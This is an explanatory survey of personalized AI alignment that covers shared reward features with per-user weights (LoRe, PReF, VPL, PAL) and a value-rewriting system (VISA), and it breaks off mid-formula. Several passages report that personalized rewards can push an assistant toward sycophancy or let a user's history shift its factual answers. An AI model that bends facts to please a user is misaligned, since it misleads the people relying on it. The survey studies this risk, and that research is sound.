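# Separating shared world knowledge from individual values in personalized AI

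## What it means to split an assistant into a shared and a personal part

An AI assistant such as ChatGPT runs on a large language model, a neural network trained on an enormous amount of text to continue whatever text it receives. The developer then trains the model further to follow instructions and answer questions. Usually one model serves every customer, but customers who ask similar questions do not all want the same answers, because their circumstances and values differ. Personalization means fitting the answers to the person asking.

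One proposal for personalization divides the assistant into a shared part, which holds knowledge and skill and is the same for everyone, and a much smaller personal part, which holds each user's values. This is attractive because knowledge takes a lot of effort to acquire and mostly does not depend on who is asking, so a developer could build and check the shared part just once. A user's values might fit into a few dozen numbers or a page of text, which the user could in principle read and correct.

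All of this assumes that knowledge and values come apart in the first place. Decision theory has a simple model in which they do.

### Beliefs and values in expected utility

A belief is what a person takes to be true or likely, and a probability can express it. A value is how much a person cares about an outcome, and a number called a utility can express that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in its entry on expected utility, combines the two into a rule for choosing under uncertainty: weight the utility of each possible outcome by its probability, add up, and take the act with the highest total. For a user $i$ the total is

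$$EU_i(a) = \sum_s p(s)\,u_i(a,s)$$

where $a$ is an act, $s$ is a state of the world that the user does not control, $p(s)$ is the probability of that state, and $u_i(a,s)$ is what the result of doing $a$ in state $s$ is worth to user $i$. The probability $p$ carries no subscript. Everything personal sits in $u_i$.

Suppose two users have the same injury. Surgery cures it with probability 0.8 and physiotherapy with probability 0.6. (A state here settles which of the treatments would work.) A cure is worth 10 to either user and a failed treatment 0, and physiotherapy is no burden to speak of. Surgery is one, with its pain and its weeks off work. User A counts that burden as 1, user B as 4:

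$$EU_A(\text{surgery}) = 0.8 \times 10 - 1 = 7, \qquad EU_A(\text{physiotherapy}) = 0.6 \times 10 = 6$$

$$EU_B(\text{surgery}) = 0.8 \times 10 - 4 = 4, \qquad EU_B(\text{physiotherapy}) = 0.6 \times 10 = 6$$

A should choose surgery and B physiotherapy. Surgery adds 0.2 to the chance of a cure, which is worth 2, so it suits anyone who counts the burden as less than 2. An assistant with the proposed split would give both users the same chances of a cure, 0.8 with surgery and 0.6 with physiotherapy, and then recommend different treatments.

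The personal part has to store how much better one outcome is than another, as well as how the outcomes rank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain and must decide whether to carry an umbrella. If "dry but encumbered", "wet" and "dry and free" have utilities of 5, 0 and 10, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility (5 versus 4). If the utilities are 4, 2 and 8, the ranking is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher expected utility (4.4 versus 4).

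But multiplying all of one person's utilities by the same positive number, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the advice. So A's 1 and B's 4 are meaningful only relative to each user's own 10 for a cure, and the theory doesn't justify concluding that surgery would hurt B four times as much as A. Philosophers call this the problem of interpersonal utility comparisons, and it arises whenever someone tries to average preferences across people.

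Dividing an assistant into shared beliefs and personal utilities may also leave something out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists risk aversion among four major challenges to expected utility theory, in a companion entry on the theory's rivals. A patient may give the worst case more weight than expected utility theory allows, and on some rival accounts this difference from other patients is neither a belief nor a utility.

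### How one reward model comes to stand for everybody

Users rarely state their utilities as numbers, so developers infer preferences from choices. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI hired 40 contractors, who wrote example answers for a language model to imitate. The contractors then ranked several of the model's outputs for the same prompt, and the researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that scores how good a response to a given prompt is. Finally, an algorithm adjusted the language model so that its responses earned higher scores. People preferred the outputs of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of GPT-3, which was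 more than a hundred times larger.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes RLHF as now only one part of the training that turns a raw model into an assistant, alongside instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. In this account, RLHF mainly shapes style and subtler preferences, which roughly separates training for preference from training for correctness. But each stage ordinarily adjusts the same network, so the separation is only between stages of training.

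Most reward models rest on the Bradley–Terry model, an older statistical model of paired comparisons. For a prompt $x$ and two responses $y$ and $y'$ with scores $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y')$, it sets the probability that a judge prefers $y$ at

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of 1 gives about 0.73, and a lead of 3 gives about 0.95. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Lambert points out that only the differences between scores matter, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change any probability.

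The formula does not account for who is choosing between the answers. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, show that fitting it to everyone's choices at once amounts to assuming a single user with the population's average preferences. They illustrate the problem with a subjective question on which 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% the other. An assistant that does not distinguish between users can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of them unhappy every time, or it can give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time. An assistant that chose its answer based on who was asking could satisfy all of them.

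A pooled model's scores don't distinguish two firmly opposed camps from a population in which everyone is nearly indifferent. To reproduce a 51/49 split between the camps, the model needs a score difference of $\ln(0.51/0.49)$, or about 0.04. It would learn the same difference from the indifferent population, though the two cases call for quite different behaviour.

In *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, Gârbacea (2026) gives an example in which 60% of people like direct answers and 40% want caveats. Gârbacea adds that the losses accumulate, so someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and style gets a model that doesn't suit them in any of the three.

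Collecting more data of the same kind does not fix this. According to *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026), even with infinitely many comparisons, the single reward ranks answers by the Borda rule, a voting rule based on how often each answer beats the alternatives, and this ranking can differ from the one by average utility. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes the stronger claim that nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous preferences.

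The case for a personal part is weaker when the people it serves disagree less. Barreto and colleagues show that where people agree, a model that ignores who is asking is often the better choice, because a more flexible model may need more examples to do as well. Ouyang and colleagues found that contractors who had contributed no training data liked InstructGPT's outputs about as much as those who had. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (Kang, 2026) describes the evidence for personalized methods as mixed, with ordinary pooled models doing as well or better in some studies.

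### Where the split could go

One place to make the split is the reward model, which scores the assistant's responses. Barreto and colleagues give theirs a large set of shared parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) and a small set for each user. The shared network scores a response on several learned criteria, called reward features, and the user's parameters set how much each criterion counts. When a new user ranks a few dozen pairs of responses, the system fits only that user's parameters. Because a reward model only scores text, its personal scores still have to steer the assistant that writes the answers. In one experiment, the researchers did this by taking up to 40 candidate responses and keeping the one with the highest score for the user.

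A developer could instead attach a personal module to the language model. The usual technique is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original parameters and adds small trainable matrices to the network. Gârbacea expects such modules to be small enough to store and swap for millions of users.

The option that needs the fewest resources changes no parameters. The system keeps a profile or memory of the user as text and gives it to the model along with the question. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, a 2026 announcement about ChatGPT's memory, describes a system that gathers a user's preferences, projects and constraints over years of conversation. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *When Personalization Misleads*, call this the dominant form of personalization and cite the memory features of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. Such a memory holds facts as well as values, since a user's projects and constraints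 are facts about that user's life.

In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) compared several placements on the same task. They took 152 value profiles from a survey of 959 Americans, each giving the importance of 19 values such as achievement or tolerance. They then had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, give advice on dilemmas in which two values conflict, and a second AI model rated which values each answer expressed. The table gives the rank correlation between those ratings and the user's priorities, where 1 is a perfect match, and a score from 1 to 5 for how coherent the answer's reasoning was.

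| Where the user's values enter | Match with the user's values | Quality of reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (unmodified model) | 0.13 | 4.00 |
| Prompt, with the full profile | 0.29 | 3.64 |
| Prompt, with only the values relevant to the question | 0.37 | 3.81 |
| LoRA modules, one per value | 0.38 | 3.70 |
| LoRA modules and the selective prompt | 0.52 | 3.41 |

A well-chosen prompt did about as well as trained modules, and the two together did better than either alone. Human raters scored the unmodified model at 4.10 and the strongest combination at 3.88, so the loss in reasoning may be smaller than it looks. The experiment measured whether answers expressed a user's values, but not whether the facts in them stayed the same from one user to the next.

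### Three tests of a clean split

A split can be "clean" in at least three senses, and a system may meet one without meeting the others.

*Separate parameters.* The easiest condition to meet is that the shared and personal parts are stored separately. Personal weights in a reward model and a LoRA module on a frozen network both meet it, and a memory file meets it trivially. But both parts still contribute to every answer, and separate storage does not stop one from interfering with the other's output.

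*Stable facts.* A more demanding condition is that factual answers do not move when the personal part changes. Exchange A's personal part for B's, and the recommendation should switch from surgery to physiotherapy while the quoted chances of a cure stay at 0.8 and 0.6. Sun and colleagues give a formal definition of one way to fail. Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $p_\theta(y \mid x,u)$ for the same probability once the model also has the information $u$ about the user. Personalization has caused a factual error when

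$$\arg\max_y p_\theta(y \mid x) = y^{\text{gold}} \quad\text{and}\quad \arg\max_y p_\theta(y \mid x,u) \neq y^{\text{gold}}$$

where $y^{\text{gold}}$ is the correct answer. In words, the model's most probable answer was right without the user's information and wrong with it. The definition is one-sided, since it ignores a wrong answer that changes into a different wrong answer; a strict reading of "clean" would count that as well.

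Sun and colleagues observed such errors in systems that personalize only through the prompt and have no personal parameters. They attribute the errors to the user's history shifting the model's internal activity in a direction that overlaps with the directions carrying factual knowledge. One precaution is to apply the personal part only when a request involves values, and Poole and Jahanbakhsh do not personalize responses to purely factual requests. This helps when a user asks how often an operation works, but it helps less when the user asks whether to have it, because that answer needs both the same fact and a value judgment.

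The remaining condition for a clean split is that both parts be identifiable, meaning that enough data of the given kind would determine each one uniquely. Some ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every shared score and halving every personal weight leaves each predicted choice unchanged. But if all the raters weighed accuracy against brevity in the same proportion, the data would determine only that one combination, and the shared part could not serve a new user who weighed the two differently.

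Kang proves a theorem about this need for variety in reward models with a shared representation and personal weights. If the users' weights together cover every direction in which an error in the shared part could change someone's best answer, a simple learning procedure's total loss from poor recommendations stays bounded, however long it runs. Otherwise, the loss of every learner in a broad class keeps growing, at least logarithmically. But Kang's condition concerns rewards, and a reward may mix belief with value. For example, a user C could turn down surgery as B does, but from doubt that it works rather than dislike of the burden.

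### The main views

Barreto and colleagues, among others, argue that people judge responses by common criteria but weight them differently, so the reward model should be split into shared features and personal weights. Other researchers would leave the knowledgeable model unchanged and put values in a separate component. In *VISA* (2026), a second model rewrites a finished answer to match a target value profile and is instructed to keep the facts. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) takes a statistical view, treating each person's reward as a draw from an unknown population. Data about other people can then fill in what one user's few choices leave open, but this often pulls the estimate toward the average, an effect called shrinkage. Sceptics answer that choices alone cannot separate what people believe from what they want, however the system is divided.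 Researchers also disagree about what everyone should have in common. Gârbacea would personalize within safety constraints that apply to all users, but someone would still have to decide what those constraints are.

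## Shared reward features with personal weights

Splitting the reward model into shared features and personal weights makes sense only if people judge answers by much the same criteria. The system then needs only enough choices from a new user to fit that user's weights.

### From a table of tastes to a reward model

The idea comes from recommender systems. Picture a table with a row for each user and a column for each film, where a cell records how much that user likes that film. Most cells are empty, because nobody has seen everything. But if tastes overlap, a few numbers per user and a few per film may be enough to fill in the rest. A table $P$ of $N$ users by $M$ films then becomes a product of two much thinner tables,

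$$P = WR$$

where each row of $W$ holds one user's $d$ weights, each column of $R$ holds one film's $d$ scores, and $d$ is far smaller than $N$ or $M$.

Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *LoRe*, carry this over to language models. (LoRe is short for low-rank reward modeling.) The "film" is now a prompt together with a response, and there are far too many possible texts to give each one a column. So a neural network $\phi$ takes the place of the columns. It reads the prompt $x$ and the response $y$ and computes the $d$ scores, which are the reward features. The reward for user $i$ is

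$$r_i(x,y) = w_i \cdot \phi(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{d} w_{ik}\,\phi_k(x,y)$$

Putting this reward into the Bradley–Terry formula gives the probability that user $i$ prefers $y$ to $y'$:

$$P_i(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(w_i \cdot [\phi(x,y) - \phi(x,y')]\big)$$

Suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and $y$ scores 1.5 higher than $y'$ on detail but 1 lower on warmth. User D has weights of 1 for detail and 0.5 for warmth. The difference in reward is $1.5 - 0.5 = 1$, so D prefers $y$ with probability 0.73. For user E, the network is the same but the weights are 0.2 and 1.3, so the difference is $0.3 - 1.3 = -1$ and the probability is 0.27.

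Barreto and colleagues calculate how much a system could gain from knowing the user. Let $z_i$ be the probability that user $i$ prefers $y$. A system that picks an answer before it knows the user can please at most a share $\max(\mathbb{E}[z_i],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[z_i])$ of users. If it picks afterwards, the maximum share is $\mathbb{E}[\max(z_i,\, 1-z_i)]$, which is never smaller. For the opposed 51/49 camps described earlier, the share rises from 0.51 to 1. For the nearly indifferent population, it stays at 0.51, so personalization doesn't help.

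### Fitting the features, then the user

Training needs the ordinary comparisons used in RLHF, plus a label showing which rater made each one. The label can be an arbitrary number, and the raters never have to explain their criteria. Gradient descent adjusts the network and all the raters' weights together to minimize

$$-\sum_i \sum_j \log \sigma\big(w_i \cdot [\phi(x_{ij}, y^+_{ij}) - \phi(x_{ij}, y^-_{ij})]\big)$$

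where $y^+_{ij}$ is the response that rater $i$ chose in comparison $j$ and $y^-_{ij}$ is the one the rater turned down. This is a hard optimization problem. Because the weights multiply the features, there are many local minima, and the result can depend on the starting point.

Adding a new user is much easier. The developer freezes $\phi$, so the feature differences for every pair the user has ranked are known, and only $w_i$ remains to be found. This is logistic regression, a standard convex problem with no bad local minima. With 32 features, the system stores only 32 numbers about the user's tastes. Barreto and colleagues point out that the compute-intensive training can run once on central hardware, while each user's weights could be fitted locally.

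A model with too few features misses criteria that people care about, but one with too many can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with nothing useful to apply to a new user. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) looked for the right number using an augmented version of PRISM, a dataset in which about 1,500 people from 75 countries rated chatbots' answers. With 40 answers per new user, using more than six features brought little improvement.

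A linear reward also makes the assistant easier to steer. Bose and colleagues describe existing methods that train one language model per reward feature, then blend the models according to any set of weights when a question arrives, so developers don't have to train a new model for each customer.

### Two forerunners

Two systems from 2024 had already combined a shared reward model with a small description of each user, though neither used this plain weighted sum.

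*Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) adds a second network, the encoder, which takes a few of the user's past choices as input. It outputs a probability distribution over a vector $z$ that stands for whatever is unobserved about that user. The reward model takes $z$ as an extra input and computes $r(x,y,z)$, which need not be linear in $z$. The encoder produces the distribution in one pass, so nothing has to be fitted for a new user. The distribution also shows how uncertain the system is. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues used this uncertainty to choose informative questions and reached the same performance with half as many.

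One test of variational preference learning (VPL) used responses that other models had already scored for qualities such as helpfulness and honesty. It simulated two users, one who cared only about helpfulness and one who cared only about honesty, and excluded the pairs of responses on which they agreed. VPL predicted 75% of the users' choices, while a pooled reward model predicted 50%. With four such users, VPL predicted 61% and the pooled model 53%.

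They also found that the learned rewards had very different scales for different users, because a choice between two answers doesn't determine the scale. To correct this, they replaced each raw reward with the probability that the response beats others in the data, which always lies between 0 and 1.

The other forerunner, *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024), borrows the ideal point model from psychology, in which each person has an ideal point in a space of possible items and prefers items closer to it. A user's ideal point is a weighted average of $K$ shared prototypes. The weights are non-negative and sum to one, so the model can't represent anyone whose ideal point falls outside the region the prototypes enclose.

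PAL did well when Chen and colleagues put disagreement into the data themselves. They added colour filters to images and gave two groups of users opposite tastes in filters. PAL predicted 95% of choices, while a reward model with a single shared taste predicted 75%. On real judgments of text summaries, using more prototypes barely changed accuracy, which was 59.3% with one, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Chen and colleagues attribute this to how the data was collected. The summary raters followed a strict rubric, and the project kept only those who agreed well enough with its researchers, which removed much of the disagreement before anyone fitted personal weights.

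### Three versions from 2025

In 2025 three groups independently proposed the weighted sum. Bose and colleagues published LoRe, Shenfeld and colleagues published PReF (personalization via reward factorization), and Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the reward-feature model.

| | LoRe | PReF | Reward-feature model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal weights | Non-negative, sum to one | Any sign, with a penalty on large values | Any sign |
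| Shared part in the main experiments | A linear map on the frozen output of an existing reward model | A small language model with one extra layer | A 2-billion-parameter language model, trained throughout |
| Questions for a new user | Random | Chosen to reduce uncertainty | Random |
| Whose preferences | Simulated users, summary raters, PRISM participants | Simulated users, 28 volunteers | Simulated users, other reward models |

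LoRe's constraint makes the weights look like percentages, so no user can give a feature a negative weight. If some people want long answers and others want short ones, LoRe has to learn length and brevity as two separate features. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measured the effect of this limitation with simulated users who often wanted opposite things. With one feature, LoRe predicted 51% of choices, about the same as chance, while a model that allowed negative weights predicted 89%. With two features, LoRe also reached 89%. LoRe can therefore represent opposing preferences if the developer allows for the extra features.

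PReF addresses the difficulty of the joint training. Shenfeld and colleagues arrange the data in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each pair of responses, recording each choice as a 1 or a 0. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard matrix factorization, to approximate the table with a low-rank one. Its two factors provide rough weights and features as a starting point for the training described above. The researchers also penalize the squared length of each weight vector, which is equivalent to a prior belief that weights are small. Without either step, results varied more between training runs.

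PReF also chooses its questions. Write $\Delta_s$ for the difference in features between the two responses in question $s$, and $w_t$ for the current estimate of the user's weights. The matrix

$$H_t = \sum_s \sigma'(w_t \cdot \Delta_s)\,\Delta_s \Delta_s^\top + \beta I$$

records how firmly the answers so far pin down the weights in each direction, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of $\sigma$ and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. The next question should be the one that maximizes $\sqrt{\Delta^\top H_t^{-1} \Delta}$. In other words, the system looks for the direction it knows least about and has a language model write two responses that differ in that direction. If a user's earlier answers have settled how much they like formality, there is no point in asking about formality again. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than forty random ones.

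### Why a few talkative raters are not enough

Barreto and colleagues add a theoretical result about how much data the shared part needs. Suppose $m$ raters, drawn at random from the population, each answer $n$ questions. Let $\ell$ be a model's loss on one question, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. The average loss on the collected data is an estimate of the model's true loss across the whole population, and for a fixed model the variance of that estimate is

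$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)$$

Here $V_{\text{within}}$ is how much the loss varies from question to question for a typical rater, and $V_{\text{between}}$ is how much the average loss varies from rater to rater. Only the $V_{\text{within}}$ term shrinks as $n$ grows. If the raters are unrepresentative, asking each of them another thousand questions gives a more precise estimate of the loss for those raters but doesn't make them more representative.

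From this variance the researchers derive a bound. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the gap between the measured loss and the true loss is at most

$$\frac{1}{3m}\left[g + \sqrt{g^2 + 18\,g\,m\left(\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{n} + V_{\text{between}}\right)}\right], \qquad g = \ln\frac{2}{\delta}$$

For example, with the invented values $\delta = 0.05$, $V_{\text{within}} = 0.05$ and $V_{\text{between}} = 0.02$, the bound is about 0.176 when 20 raters answer 10 questions each. If those raters answered infinitely many questions, it would fall only to 0.167. With 200 raters answering 10 questions each, it is 0.037.

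A companion bound covers the model that training selects, rather than one fixed in advance. It has the same form, plus a term for the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different models that training could have selected. More flexible models therefore need more raters, but the number needed rises slowly.

For a fixed total number of answers, the bound is lowest when every answer comes from a newly sampled rater. That is hard to do exactly here, because a single answer gives almost no information about a rater's weights. The bound is still a reason to use many raters with modest workloads, whereas the InstructGPT data came from about 40 contractors. The raters must also differ from one another in the right ways, as Kang's theorem about variety requires, and they should resemble the eventual users. When Barreto and colleagues drew raters and users from different populations, accuracy fell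 for both the reward-feature model and an ordinary pooled model, but it fell much more for the pooled model.

### How well the weights predict choices

Barreto and colleagues simulated users so that they could control how much the users disagreed. They defined 13 measurable properties of a response, including its length, its share of adverbs, its alliteration and how many of its words are synonyms of words in the prompt. Each simulated user either likes or dislikes each property, which allows $2^{13} = 8{,}192$ different users, and always chooses the response with the higher total score. In the standard setting, 60 users labelled a training set of about 61,000 pairs of responses, and each user had a 70% chance of liking any given property. The model had no access to the 13 properties and learned 32 features of its own from the users' choices. The researchers then tested it on 500 users who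 were not used in training.

After 10 ranked pairs from a new user, the model correctly predicted 70.5% of that user's other choices, compared with 62.6% for a pooled reward model. Accuracy rose to about 77% with 30 pairs and 79% with 90. With fewer than 10 pairs, the personal weights did worse than the pooled model, with accuracy of 55% after one pair and 59% after five. The fitting procedure uses no information about other people's weights, so it has no sensible default when a user has ranked only a few pairs.

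These users also suit the method unusually well because their preferences are weighted sums and never contradict themselves. A test less favorable to the method used publicly available reward models as the users, eight for one dataset and ten for another, and held out each in turn as the new user. It included only the pairs on which at least three of these models disagreed with the majority. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases.

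When given 10 of an artificial user's ranked pairs in the prompt, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o predicted the user's next choice no better than chance. Both models are now old, and a taste for adverbs is an unusual preference to infer, so this is weak evidence about what a current assistant could learn from a conversation.

Of the three groups, only Shenfeld and colleagues tested personalized answers on live users. They recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdocs in technical fields at Harvard and MIT, and showed each one 30 prompts with two answers per prompt. The first 15 choices set the volunteer's weights. For the other 15 prompts, the volunteer chose between GPT-4o's default answer and a personalized revision of it. The system had generated many revisions with random pairs of traits, such as formal and concise, and picked the one that scored best under the volunteer's weights.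 Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%.

That effect is real, but it is less clear how much of it comes from the personal weights. The volunteers never compared their own revision with one picked using somebody else's weights, or the average person's. Perhaps most of them liked a certain style more than GPT-4o's default. Some volunteers also chose the personalized answer nearly every time, while others were close to indifferent. Shenfeld and colleagues learned their features from simulated users with a small set of traits, and they suggest that these features may not have covered what the indifferent volunteers cared about.

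In simulations where language models acted as both the users and the judges, PReF's answers beat the unpersonalized ones 83% of the time after 10 choices from the user, compared with 80% for VPL's and 59% for PAL's. VPL matched PReF after five choices but stopped improving at 10. Barreto and colleagues also found their model and VPL about equal on the four-user test above, at 61.6% and 61.5%. The weighted sum seems to be at least as good as VPL's encoder, and it is considerably simpler.

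On PRISM, Shenfeld and colleagues also compared PReF with the instructions that participants had written for their ideal chatbot. Answers that followed those instructions beat unpersonalized answers in 62% of comparisons, while PReF's answers did so in 77% after five choices. But language models playing the participants judged the comparisons and had also supplied PReF's training data, which may have given PReF an advantage.

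LoRe predicted new users' choices better than a pooled model in three tests. In the first, Bose and colleagues simulated 1,000 new users whose tastes were mixtures of ten existing reward models. When those tastes were very diverse, LoRe predicted 93.3% of choices after nine examples per user, against 86.4% for the pooled model. The gain was smaller for real people rating summaries, at 66.7% against 64.3%. On PRISM, LoRe reached 71.0% for new users, against 61.0% for the pooled model, although each user had supplied fewer than four examples on average.

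Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce LoRe's reported accuracies, which, they say LoRe's authors told them, were affected by a bug in the released preprocessing code. On corrected data from Community Alignment, a large multi-country set of real preferences, LoRe memorized its raters' choices, fitting 99.5% of the training pairs but predicting only 61% of new ones. The off-the-shelf reward model it started from predicted 64%. A version with signed weights and a different penalty reached 67%, but the improvement came entirely from a better shared direction, not from the personal weights. The ten-point gain on PRISM is weak evidence until someone replicates it.

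Later work tries to learn more from each answer a user gives. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object that LoRe and PReF estimate each user's weights in isolation and treat the estimate as exact. These methods represent a user who always picks the formal response and one who wavers between styles with equal confidence, each as a single point. Their system represents each user as a probability distribution and gives uncertain scores less influence during training. It outperformed LoRe, PReF, VPL and PAL on three benchmarks. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) instead trains a shared starting point from which a model can adapt to each user with little data.

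### Why an ordinary reward model won't do

Most developers already have a reward model trained on pooled choices, but fitting personal weights on top of one barely improved accuracy when Barreto and colleagues tried it. They froze everything except the last layer of their pooled model and fitted that layer separately for each of the 500 new users, with 10 examples apiece. Accuracy was 62.9%, compared with 62.6% for the same model without any tuning. The reward-feature model scored 70.5% with the same number of examples.

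Their explanation, which is plausible, is that features learned without telling the raters apart don't capture how people differ. If half the raters like jokes and half dislike them, jokes don't help predict the average choice, so training on the average doesn't lead the network to represent them. That information is then missing when someone tries to personalize the model.

The pooled model may also have done worse because it had more weights to fit. Its last layer has 1,024 inputs, so the researchers were fitting 1,024 weights to 10 examples, compared with only 32 weights for the reward-feature model. A pooled model could therefore contain the right information and still fail this test. LoRe relies on a similar idea, since it learns its features as combinations of a frozen reward model's outputs. In either case, a developer can't just add the personal part at the end, because the features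 have to be trained on choices labeled with the rater who made them.

Even labels may not be enough if no two raters judged the same thing. Shenfeld and colleagues found that in most public datasets, including the original PRISM, several people rarely judge the same pair of responses. If D and E answer different questions, a difference in their choices could come from the questions or from their tastes. The researchers therefore simulated 50 judgments for each pair, and they consider a large dataset of overlapping human judgments an important goal.

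### The same choices from different features

There is also an ambiguity that more data cannot remove. Let $R$ be any invertible $d \times d$ matrix. Then

$$w_i^\top \phi(x,y) = \big(w_i^\top R^{-1}\big)\big(R\,\phi(x,y)\big)$$

If the developer replaces the features $\phi$ with $R\phi$ and adjusts everyone's weights to match, every reward and predicted choice stays the same. Shenfeld and colleagues noticed this because it let the weights or the features grow very large during training.

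Rescaling the features is harmless, but mixing them is more of a problem. Users D and E have weights of (1, 0.5) and (0.2, 1.3) on detail and warmth. If we replace those features with their sum and their difference (detail minus warmth), the matching weights are (0.75, 0.25) for D and (0.75, −0.55) for E. In the earlier example, $y$ led by 1.5 on detail and trailed by 1 on warmth, so it now leads by 0.5 on the sum and by 2.5 on the difference. D's total is $0.375 + 0.625 = 1$ and E's is $0.375 - 1.375 = -1$, the same as before.

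In the original description, both users like both features but to different degrees, whereas in the new one they agree perfectly about one feature and want opposite things from the other. No set of choices, however large, could favour either description, so the weights are not identifiable, although their predictions can be. Even which users count as similar depends on the description, because changing $R$ changes the distances between weight vectors.

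The three versions do little to resolve the ambiguity. PReF penalizes long weight vectors, which discourages extreme scales, but rotating the features doesn't change any vector's length, so the penalty is the same for every rotation. LoRe requires each user's weights to be non-negative and sum to one, which rules out many alternatives. But one can always move every user's weights part of the way toward equal weights and compensate by exaggerating the differences between the features. Eldagla and colleagues accept the ambiguity and report only quantities that it doesn't affect, such as the overall direction in which a user's reward increases.

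Shenfeld and colleagues were able to name PReF's features. They found the directions along which the feature scores varied most, then had GPT-4 compare the responses at the two ends of each. The labels included "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness", which are close to the traits they had given their simulated users. This is good evidence that the features as a group captured the relevant traits. But the individual axes depend on the researchers' choice to look for the greatest variation, and a different choice would have produced different axes with different names.

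*FaST* (2025) avoids the problem by fixing the features first. Each feature has its own frozen reward model, so the system learns only the user's weights. The weight on formality then reflects how much the user values formality, as long as the formality scorer works. But users can't express a preference for anything outside the fixed set of features.

### Facts, values and features

For Barreto and colleagues' artificial users, the features are shared facts, such as the length of a response, and the weights are personal values, such as liking long responses. This is because the researchers built the users that way. In general, though, the features are whatever helps to predict choices between texts, and they don't contain the assistant's knowledge of the world. In the surgery example, the 0.8 chance of a cure would come from the language model that writes the answer, and the reward model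 would only help decide which answer the user sees.

Barreto and colleagues see some protection in this arrangement. If the language model produces only accurate candidates and the reward model merely picks among them, personalization mostly changes matters such as style. But language models also produce inaccurate candidates, and a user's weights could favour one of them. The researchers warn that personalized rewards may encourage sycophancy, and they recommend instructions for raters that separate real differences of taste from the denial of facts.

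Accuracy can easily become one of the things that vary by user. When Shenfeld and colleagues extended PRISM, they had a language model rewrite answers to suit particular participants. By their description, a participant who valued factual answers might get a more correct version, and one who valued creativity might get a more imaginative one. A reward model trained on such pairs may well learn correctness as just another preference, which some users weigh heavily and others don't.

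A developer could try to prevent this by giving everyone the same large weight on accuracy. Barreto and colleagues note that it should be easy to add hand-made features for agreed standards such as factuality. But the learned features would remain, and training can spread sensitivity to accuracy across several of them, mixed with formality or length. A user's weights on those features could still counteract the fixed weight.

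## A fixed knowledge model with a separate value module

Some researchers want to keep a user's preferences from affecting what the system treats as fact by designing it with a fixed model for knowledge and a separate module for values.

### Why freeze the model?

An ordinary language model stores its knowledge and its values in the same parameters, so training aimed at one may disturb the other. *VISA* tests this by fine-tuning (further training) three language models of different sizes on apparently neutral material from mathematics, medicine and law. The researchers asked each model 60 questions and had GPT-4o compare the answers with fixed reference answers. Each comparison used one of four scales, such as collectivism versus individualism or traditional versus progressive gender roles. A model's position on a scale was the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o rated the model's answer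 as closer to a chosen end of the scale than the reference answer was.

The models' positions moved sharply after the fine-tuning, although it wasn't intended to change their values. The researchers call this value drift and attribute it to biases absorbed from the training texts. That is plausible, but training on mathematics may also make a model's answers terser or less hedged, and GPT-4o could mistake this change in style for a change in values. The test also suggests that learning new knowledge can disturb a model's values, while developers of personalized assistants mostly need to know whether the reverse happens.

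### How VISA rewrites an answer

VISA leaves the knowledgeable model alone and edits what it produces, in four steps:

1. The frozen model answers the user's question.
2. A detector scores the answer on ten values from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Scores run from −1, for an answer that opposes the value, to 1, for one that strongly promotes it.
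3. A translator turns the user's instruction into a shift in these scores.
4. A rewriter produces a new version of the answer that aims for the shifted scores.

Suppose an answer about changing jobs scores 0.5 on security and 0 on stimulation, and the user asks for something more adventurous. The translator might produce a shift of −0.5 on security and +1 on stimulation, which makes the target 0 on security and 1 on stimulation. In general the target is

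$$v_{\text{target}} = \text{clip}(v_{\text{orig}} + \Delta v,\, -1,\, 1)$$

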